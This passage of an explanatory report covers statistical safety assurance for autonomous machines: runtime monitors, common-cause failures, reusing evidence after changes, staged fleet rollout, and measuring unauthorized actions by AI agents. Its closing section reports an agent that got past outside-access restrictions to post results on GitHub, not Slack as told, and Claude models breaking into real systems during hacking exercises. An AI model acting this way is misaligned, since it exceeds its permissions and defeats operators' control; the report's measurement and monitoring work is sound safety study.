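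In one simulated run, the software missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and belief in the claim dropped and then partly recovered. In another run, without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A third, short run at night left considerable uncertainty because it contained too little evidence.

The penalty makes the method useful as an alarm, but the number it produces is hard to interpret. Herd and colleagues say they depart from Bayesian updating to get a faster response. A belief of 0.876 is therefore not the probability that the claim is true, and it is also not a guaranteed minimum of the kind that conservative Bayesian inference provides.

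The definition of a violation can also raise confidence when it shouldn't. Software that missed 45% of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, because the threshold is half. Confidence in it would rise with every window, even though its performance was far worse than in the tests, where it missed only about 4%. An image with no cones in range also counts as a success, so confidence in a car's cone detection could rise while it drove along a road with no cones. The monitor could avoid both problems by leaving out images without cones and setting a threshold closer to the performance the claim requires.

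On a real road, the monitor would not have the simulator's record of where every cone is. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a cone hidden in one window will often still be hidden in the next. Herd and colleagues plan to account for this in later work.

When confidence falls, the company still has to decide what to do. Herd and colleagues suggest acting only if the fall lasts for a set time or number of observations, so that the company doesn't keep switching a function off and on. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect the company to work out which claims the evidence affects, and then either rebut the evidence or act on it. Possible actions include lowering the vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain areas and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet.

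Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow a company to rebut a breach by arguing, for example, that there have been no significant incidents or that another system is making up for the weaker one. The company can test the second claim by measuring how often the other system detects the pedestrians that the weaker one misses. A lack of incidents is a poor reason to dismiss a breach, because practical drift also produces no incidents until the remaining safeguards fail.

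## Estimating how much a protective monitor reduces risk

A company may accept a weakness in one component because it expects a protective monitor to catch the resulting errors. To credit the monitor in a safety case, the company has to estimate how many accidents the monitor prevents and how many still happen. The share of errors the monitor detects in a test is a poor guide to either number. Both numbers can also change when engineers retrain the controller, even if the monitor stays the same.

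### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare three versions of the same machine: one without the monitor, one with it, and an ideal one whose perception software is always right. For each version, a safety score *S* adds up how safe the machine is at every step after it receives a given camera image. A mission score *M* does the same for its progress. The analyst averages the differences between these scores over all the images the machine could receive in its operational design domain, giving more weight to common ones:

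safety gain = average of *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = average of *S*(ideal) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = average of *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the total hazard from perception errors in the machine without a monitor. The safety gain is negative if the monitor's interventions cause more harm than they prevent.

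Nobody can work out everything that might follow from an image, so analysts use a set of labelled test images and a simpler score. The simplest version counts errors. For *n* images,

safety gain = errors rejected / *n*

residual hazard = errors accepted / *n*

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / *n*

Suppose the delivery robots' software misreads 200 of 10,000 images, and the monitor rejects 150 of the misread images and 300 that the software read correctly. The safety gain is 0.015, the residual hazard is 0.005 and the availability cost is 0.03. Dividing the safety gain by the software's 2% error rate gives the monitor's sensitivity, 75%.

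### Why detection accuracy can mislead

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car that mistakes a 30 speed-limit sign for a 20 is in much less danger than one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30. The count also leaves out what the machine does after an alarm.

Guerin and colleagues tested how much this matters in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its software detected a person in the area ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared and vanished implausibly. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor both by its errors and by the accidents that occurred.

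| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught 76% of the errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of images. By the second, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the car's running time by 80 percentage points. The loss of running time was so much larger than the rate of false alarms because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If each image independently had a 6.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 images on average, and each run had 220.

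With a real car, the second score would show a smaller loss from false alarms, because the car could set off again, and a smaller gain from the monitor, because the car could not stop instantly as the simulated one did. The figures also imply only 8 accidents, of which the monitor prevented 4, so the 95% range for the share prevented is about 16% to 84%.

A monitor's false alarms can be dangerous, as in the case of a monitor for drones that make emergency landings. The drone's software proposes landing zones from a camera image, and the monitor examines each zone at higher resolution and rejects any that contain a road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual zones, but about a third when scored on where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a safe zone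 sometimes left only a worse one. On some images, the monitor increased the hazard.

Tests on stored images also tend to overstate the system's safety. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed several safety violations that such tests had missed. An assessor who has only a monitor's detection rate should therefore not report it in a safety case as the share of accidents the monitor prevents.

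### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the error-counting measures to test whether several kinds of monitor work better together. They tested the monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The images came from LARD, a public dataset generated largely with Google Earth Studio. They found that only 64% of its 12,212 training images fell within the intended approach path and removed the rest before training.

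The first monitor checks operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the approach path, which starts three nautical miles out. It can't check the weather because the dataset doesn't record it. The second measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The third records the ranges of the network's internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside those ranges.

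The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
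|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected many images that the network had read correctly, amounting to 31% of all images. An aircraft that used only the accepted images would still get a wrong answer for 17.7% of them, compared with 20.2% of all images without a monitor.

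The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting the same share at random would have achieved nearly as much, about 0.082. Only the monitor of internal values clearly did better than chance by itself, with almost twice the gain of random rejection. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

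This comparison slightly understates the performance of the monitor of operating conditions. The monitor is meant to keep the network from operating outside the approach path, so rejecting an image from there is correct even if the network happened to find the runway.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with five kinds of fault at three strengths each. The monitor of operating conditions could not detect any of these faults, because the recorded position and angles stayed the same. The other two monitors failed in different places:

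| Image fault | Images with an error | Errors caught by the unusual-image monitor | Its availability cost | Errors caught by the internal-value monitor | Its availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | All | 67.9% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | All | 18.4% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% | 66.6% | 27% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 13.4% | 16% | 10.8% |

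The unusual-image monitor caught every error in noisy images because it rejected almost every noisy image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for faults that are rare in practice. The monitor missed images with frosted blur, which look as if seen through frosted glass, much more often, perhaps because the blur changes the four measured properties less.

The internal-value monitor did worst under severe noise, when the network most needed checking. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's processing, so anything that disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. It also checks only the runways that the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely.

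They conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. In the experiment, images were also judged one at a time, without simulating landings. An aircraft can wait for the next images if it loses a few, but may have to abandon the landing if it loses them all near the ground. The results can't be used to estimate how many accidents the monitors would prevent.

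### Failures with a common cause

On the uncorrupted images, the three monitors individually missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 49% for the three together, and they missed 52%. The estimate was close probably because the monitors examine quite different things, but an assessor can't count on multiplication being this accurate.

Engineers learned this from software with two *channels*, meaning two separately built programs, either of which can make the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments in which such programs did not fail independently. The usual explanation is that some situations are difficult for any program. If the first channel fails, the situation is probably a difficult one, so the second is more likely to fail as well. For channels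 A and B with failure probabilities *p*A and *p*B, the probability that both fail is

*p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θ is the chance that a channel fails in a particular situation, and the covariance measures how strongly the two channels' chances of failure vary together across situations. Suppose each channel fails in one crossing in 1,000, but only in fog, which affects 1% of crossings. Each channel therefore fails in 10% of foggy crossings. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all crossings, or one in 10,000, whereas multiplying the two overall rates would give one in a million.

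In this example, a second channel still prevents nine failures out of ten, but not 999 out of 1,000. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that engineers never assume that channels fail independently and instead estimate the correlation between failures, from experiments where possible.

A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause, such as mud on a shared camera, defeats both the system and its safeguard. Suppose the delivery robots' controller makes a dangerous mistake in one crossing in 10,000, and the monitor missed 1% of the mistakes that engineers staged to test it. Multiplying gives a rate of

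10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that 10% of the controller's real mistakes have a cause that also blinds the monitor, and that the staged mistakes included none of these. The monitor misses all of that 10% and 1% of the rest, so the rate is

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵

This is almost 11 times the first estimate. Even if only 1% of the mistakes had a shared cause, the rate would be about twice the first estimate.

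Retraining can make the monitor's contribution disappear. If engineers retrain the controller and remove every mistake except those with a shared cause, the controller's own rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The monitor misses all the mistakes that remain, so the rate for the whole system falls only from 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵:

| In 10 million crossings | Controller's mistakes | Mistakes the monitor misses |
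|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1,000 | 10 |
| With shared causes | 1,000 | 109 |
| After retraining | 100 | 100 |

The controller has improved tenfold, but the system has improved by only 8%. An assessor who kept using the 1% miss rate would report one missed mistake in 10 million crossings, when the true number is 100.

Multiplying the two rates works if the monitor's miss rate is measured on the mistakes that this controller actually makes. That rate is 10.9% before retraining and 100% after it. To estimate it, the assessor has to collect real mistakes as well as staged ones. A sample of 30 would probably be enough to reveal the problem, because the chance that none of the 30 has a shared cause is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The original robots would take about 300,000 crossings to make 30 mistakes, and a better controller would take longer.

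### How retraining affected a simulated car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA. Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, and they saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout, tracked objects ahead with lidar and braked if the car came too close. The controller did not use the lidar, so the two had separate sensors, which is recommended practice.

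Each version attempted 2,400 trips in four levels of traffic, and each trip ended with an arrival or a crash. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the trips with the monitor on. They defined *coverage* as the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
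|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, version 5 of the controller crashed less often than version 2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor it crashed more often. On average, crashes fell by 31% without the monitor and rose by 13% with it. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. An assessor who measured coverage on version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre instead of the 0.174 observed, an underestimate of 39%.

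The drop in coverage is much too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on up to 600 trips. The rise in the complete car's crash rate is less certain, and in normal traffic it is too small to mean much. Training also made the complete car safer over the whole study. Version 1 had more crashes than version 5 at every level of traffic, with or without the monitor.

Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect can happen but doesn't show how common it is. Even after the most training, their car still crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the monitor. They also let the monitor brake only in the two seconds before a crash they already knew would happen, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. On a real road, a monitor's sudden braking could lead to a rear-end collision, and a controller that learned bolder manoeuvres might trigger such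 braking more often.

They conclude that a company must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This costs much more than testing them separately, and the simple multiplication was attractive because it avoided that cost. Another option is to update the monitor as well. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules about when perception software is unreliable and can resume learning each time engineers retrain that software. But an updated monitor needs new evidence of its own.

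### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities without knowing how the failures are correlated. The second must be the probability that the monitor has any dangerous fault, not the rate at which it fails.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its probability of failure was required to be no higher than one in 1,000 per demand (an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

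Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would defeat it. The argument has three steps:

- The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have made the system safe.
- If B is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst, that B fails every time A does.
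- Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Knowing it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this one, so the two probabilities multiply.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most

*p*A × *p*B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. The second step makes the bound very cautious, because an imperfect B would probably still work on most demands.

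The bound also avoids the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found. A perfect monitor stops every dangerous mistake, whatever mix of mistakes the controller makes, so retraining the controller changes *p*A but not *p*B. This holds only if the new controller stays within the conditions for which engineers judged the monitor. If the robots learned to cross faster, for example, a monitor that had always stopped them in time might no longer do so.

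In practice, nobody knows *p*A or *p*B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make a fault in B more likely too. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements, in which case *p*A is 0.0001 and *p*B is 1%. Otherwise *p*A is 0.01 and *p*B is 50%. The average values are then 0.00109 and 5.9%, and their product is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. But the correct bound is the average of the products:

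0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁴

This is nearly eight times higher. If the assessor knows only the two averages and not how the beliefs are linked, the bound can be as high as the smaller average, and the assessor then can't claim any risk reduction from the second channel.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links can only come from something the two channels share, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They suggest giving this possibility a probability *C* and assuming that the system always fails if it is true. The bound becomes approximately

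*C* + *P*A × *P*B

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average values. They think evidence could support a *C* as low as 10⁻⁷ but propose 10⁻⁵, in line with the limits that British assessors place on claims about any system. With *P*A at 10⁻⁴ and *P*B at 1%, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from *C*. Making the first channel ten times more reliable would lower it by only 8%.

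Whether *C* absorbs all the dependence is a matter of judgement. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) treats the assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers more cautiously. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails too rarely to matter much in practice.

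It is unclear whether any monitor for an autonomous machine is simple enough to be perfect. Evidence for a small *P*B includes a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. A single failure shows that B is imperfect, and engineers then have to replace it. Engineers might be able to build a perfect monitor that cuts a robot's motor above a set speed, provided that the speed reading is accurate and stopping is safe.

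A monitor that has to recognize an approaching van can apply a proven braking rule correctly and still miss a van hidden by fog. Perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense means preventing every critical failure, so a monitor known to miss vans in fog is certain to be imperfect, and its *p*B is 1. The bound is then no lower than the controller's own failure rate. The company can still show that the monitor reduces risk, but only by measuring how many of the current controller's mistakes it catches.

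## Carrying evidence over to new software, new places and larger fleets

A failure rate describes one software version in one mix of conditions, and companies keep changing both. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write the rate as a sum over the types of demand a system meets:

failure rate = sum of (share of demands of each type × failure rate for that type)

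Suppose the delivery robots move to a snowier city with the same software.

| Type of crossing | Share in the old city | Share in the new city | Injuries per million crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 60% | 0.1 |
| Rain or darkness | 18% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Snow | 2% | 10% | 2.0 |
| All crossings | 100% | 100% | 0.17 in the old city, 0.35 in the new |

The overall injury rate doubles even though the robots haven't changed. A software update would change the injury rate for each type of crossing but not the share of crossings of each type.

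The owner would not know those injury rates so exactly. Even if there were no injuries in the 200,000 crossings in snow, the owner could conclude only that the rate in snow is at most 15 per million. That uncertainty could add up to 0.3 injuries per million to the overall rate in the old city and up to 1.5 in the new one.

### Discarding the old record or keeping all of it

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the record from before the change is still relevant.

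Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, say that repeating full-scale road testing before each software update would probably be unaffordable. Even Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for more than 16 months to cover RAND's 275 million miles.

Keeping the whole record after a software update is worse than discarding it, because the error favours the company. Waymo's September 2025 software release caused cars to pass stopped school buses, a defect that no number of miles on the previous version could have revealed.

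### Giving the old record partial credit

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a method between these extremes. Their example is an autonomous car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. They count exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of events in traffic. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and begins with these beliefs:

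- 80% confidence that the winter failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.
- The same 80% confidence about the summer rate.
- 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

The last belief is the *no-worse-than assumption*, and its strength is called φ. The method then uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with these beliefs and the driving record.

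Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 after 200 failure-free summer scenarios without a winter record. Adding 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that those winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one summer scenario for every eight winter scenarios.

The two confidence figures seem higher than the lowest values that the stated beliefs allow. The prior below satisfies all of those beliefs and has a form that Salako and colleagues derived in 2021. The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by the chance of completing 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

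| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Starting probability | Weight after the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.621 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.082 |

The claim is true only where the summer rate is 1 in 10,000, so the confidence is

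0.621 / (0.621 + 0.030 + 0.082) ≈ 0.847

Without the winter record, the same prior gives 0.827. The winter driving therefore adds 2 percentage points instead of 5.5, and is worth about 160 summer scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so they may have used an unstated assumption. Both calculations give the old record a small fraction of the weight of new driving.

### Why the confidence levels off

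A long record of winter driving eventually rules out the possibility that the car is unsafe in winter. The assessor also gave a probability of up to 10% to the car being safe in winter but unsafe in summer, and only summer driving can reduce that doubt.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate the ceiling. They assume that the assessor would hold the no-worse-than belief with the same confidence whatever the old failure rate turned out to be, which they call *unconditional improvement*. As the old record grows, the lowest confidence approaches

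φ(1 − ε)^*n* / [φ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Here *n* is the number of new scenarios without a failure, ε is the goal of 1 in 10,000 and *p* is the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. With φ at 0.9, the ceiling is 90% before any summer driving and 91.5% after 200 summer scenarios. It reaches 95% after about 830. An assessor with no winter record would need about 1,730, so even an unlimited winter record only halves the number of summer scenarios needed, roughly.

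If the assessor believes only that the summer failure rate is probably no higher than the winter rate, more winter scenarios without failures can eventually reduce confidence. With the prior in the table and 200 summer scenarios, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 0.755 after 10,000. By then the record strongly favours a car that never fails in winter, and under this prior such a car is always too dangerous in summer. Few assessors would believe that, but their stated beliefs don't exclude it. A belief in unconditional improvement does exclude it, so an assessor has to decide which of the two beliefs the evidence supports.

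### What supports the no-worse-than belief

In one example from Salako and colleagues, a company replaces its software with a product built by better methods. Such products are usually more reliable, but this one may be unusually poor, or the old one may have been unusually good. Confidence in the new product rests on how such products generally compare, so an excellent record for the old one makes it less likely that the new one is at least as good. In another example, the company repairs a known defect in the existing software or adds an independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle. There is then reason to expect no loss of safety, however good the old version was.

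Repairs sometimes introduce new defects, and a monitor's false alarms can cause accidents. The case for carrying evidence over is weaker still after retraining, which can improve the controller without making the car safer when the controller and monitor work together.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their 90% figure for the change of season by noting that the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. They give no formula for deriving 90% from those shares, and fewer adverse scenarios do not guarantee fewer failures. Suppose the car fails in 40 of every million adverse scenarios and 1 of every million others. The overall failure rate is then about 6.5 per million scenarios in winter and 4.5 in summer. But if summer's adverse scenarios involve low sun and more cyclists, and the car fails in them twice as often, the summer rate is about 8.1, which is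 higher than the winter rate.

A company could also base φ on its own history of changes. If none of its last 20 updates made the vehicles less safe, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of harmless updates is only 86%. It would need 299 harmless updates in a row to raise that limit to 99%. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, which takes a long record for every version if the failures that matter are rare.

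Small doubts about φ can greatly increase the amount of driving needed to support a safety claim. Zhao and colleagues return to the confident assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death to accept that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The table shows how much more driving the same claim needs in a second city or for a new software version.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
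|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city. There, the assessor started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, whereas for the second city the assessor had only the comparison with the first. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the old evidence, but say that comparing the results with and without it can be informative. An assessor who has independent grounds for the same 90% confidence in the second city should state that belief too.

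### Releasing a fleet in stages

If the failure rate stays constant, a fleet ten times larger causes ten times the expected harm. Suppose each delivery robot makes 10,000 crossings a year and injures 0.2 people per million crossings. A fleet of 1,000 robots should injure about two people a year and a fleet of 10,000 about 20, an increase that a regulator who looked only at the rate would miss.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from an undiscovered defect. Suppose an update raises the rate to 10 injuries per million crossings, and the company takes a week to notice and stop the robots. At about 27 crossings a day each, 100 robots would injure 0.19 people on average in that week, and 10,000 robots would injure 19. But a defect takes longer to show up in a small fleet. The 100 robots would run for about 37 days on average before the first injury.

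Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a record without mishaps can support. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the vehicle has no design fault that could cause a mishap. If that confidence is 92%, then after a period without mishaps there is at least a 95% chance that about five times as much further operation will also be free of them.

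The worst case for this assessor is a fault of middling frequency. A vehicle that failed often would probably have done so already, and one that failed extremely rarely would probably survive the next stage as well. The most awkward fault is one that has roughly a 70% chance of staying hidden during the first period. The chance of no mishap over the next five periods of the same length is then

(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7⁶) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 0.95

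The allowance is an amount of total operation, so a larger fleet uses it up sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for 24 months without a mishap, and those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 vehicle-months of operation.

| Plan after month 24 | How far ahead the record supports operation |
|---|---|
| Keep five vehicles | 120 months |
| Add 10 vehicles a month | 10 months |
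| Add 3 a month for a year, then 10 a month | 15.4 months at the lowest point |

As the new vehicles operate without mishaps, the period grows again. If a fleet grows at a steady rate from the start, the period is about 1.45 times the one already completed, whatever that rate is. The company can therefore decide in advance how much warning time it wants and set production to match.

Most of the 95% comes from the assessor's confidence before the trial. That confidence would need to be about 95% for the record to support 100 times as much operation as it contains. If it were 82%, the record would support only as much further operation as the vehicles had already completed. The accepted risk also accumulates when a company renews its permission at every stage. If the assessor starts with 92% confidence, the total risk can approach the initial doubt of 8%.

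Bishop and colleagues consider their method most suitable for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. A car on public roads is too complex for anyone to believe it has no dangerous fault. For its first months, they suggest an approximation based on a belief that any mishaps are extremely rare. With 80% confidence in that belief and a target of 90% for each stage, one test car's month without a mishap justifies running three cars for the next month. Those four vehicle-months would then justify running 12 cars for a month. They stop at nine cars, which after a month brings the total to 13 vehicle-months and justifies another 4.3 months with the same nine.

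A single mishap removes all confidence under this method. That is reasonable in a small trial, where a mishap would be a strong warning, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target. The method also assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an assessor could keep counting the old record if an update can be shown not to reduce safety, but they have not yet combined the two calculations.

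Adding vehicles to a fleet can change the conditions it operates in. If fifty robotaxis stop in the same power cut, they can block an ambulance's route, whereas one stopped robotaxi may just be a nuisance. A pilot fleet could operate for years without revealing this problem. A few test vehicles also can't visit every district where the full fleet will work, so a company needs to check at each stage of expansion whether the new vehicles are operating in the same conditions as the old ones.

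### Detecting a change in conditions

Monitoring data can show directly how often vehicles meet each condition. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a scheme in which cars send driving data to the manufacturer, which updates its estimate of the mix of situations and recalculates the risk. When the cars enter a new city, the mix changes, and the manufacturer runs more tests if the estimated risk is too high.

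Simply comparing counts can raise false alarms. Suppose 10% of the robots' crossings normally take place in rain, but in one week 13% of 100,000 crossings do. If the crossings were independent, the difference would be more than 30 standard errors, far too large to be chance. But thousands of crossings share the same weather, so one wet afternoon could cause it. The analyst should treat each day as one observation and compare the week with the same season in earlier years.

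*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares the mix of weather and road types in a set of test scenarios with the mix expected in service. It reports the match as an interval, which is wider when there is little data. The 2026 paper on reusing evidence proposes using this measure to support φ, which would make the no-worse-than belief easier for an outsider to check.

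Once the mix of conditions has changed, an analyst needs a separate failure rate for each condition to recalculate the overall rate. *CUBICS* uses a failure probability for each situation instead of one average. Dividing the data this way leaves a shorter record for each condition, as with the robots in snow.

Some changes don't fit any category that engineers have defined, such as a new design of road sign. A detector of unusual inputs can help here, because it compares sensor data with the training data and needs no list of conditions. If it flags 3% of crossings in the new city and flagged 1% in the old one, the robots are probably meeting something new. The effect on the failure rate depends on how dangerous the flagged crossings are:

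| Danger of a flagged crossing compared with others | Change in the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| The same | None |
| 10 times as dangerous | Up 17% |
| 50 times as dangerous | Up 66% |

The detector can't distinguish between these cases because it measures how common the unusual crossings are, not how often the robots fail in them. It can also raise no alarm while the failure rate rises. After a faulty software update, the robots would see the same streets as before but make more mistakes on them. In a new city, drivers might be less willing to stop for a robot, even though each camera image would look familiar.

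The alarm still gives the owner a reason to stop relying on the old record. The owner can treat the flagged crossings as a new condition, have people review them, and keep the robots away from the places where they occur until there is some evidence of how safe these crossings are. If reviewers find no injuries in 50,000 flagged crossings, the 95% upper bound for those crossings is 60 injuries per million. Because flagged crossings are 3% of all crossings, they could still add as many as 1.8 injuries per million to the overall rate.

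## Measuring unauthorized actions by software agents

Some software agents work for hours without supervision, running commands, reading files and visiting websites. Their operators can record every step but have still discovered some serious failures only months after they happened. In 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on agents that had done things nobody authorized.

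### Defining the failure and the exposure

An agent's log can contain its commands, its use of tools such as a web browser, and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes down as it works. To judge whether an action was authorized, a reviewer also needs the agent's instructions, which may forbid an action that would otherwise be fine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The directions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them there.

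OpenAI also found that each step an agent takes can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result, so reviewers have to judge the whole sequence. OpenAI grades the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Assigning this grade takes the same kind of judgement as deciding which robotaxi bumps a reasonable person would report.

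The rate of unauthorized actions depends on which tasks an analyst includes, as well as on whether exposure is counted in actions, hours or tasks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. After finding a fourth incident, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. If each transcript is one run, the rate is 6 in 141,000 by the first count and 7 in 481 million by the second, which is almost 3,000 times lower. The second rate is lower because that count included many more transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely, not because the models behaved better.

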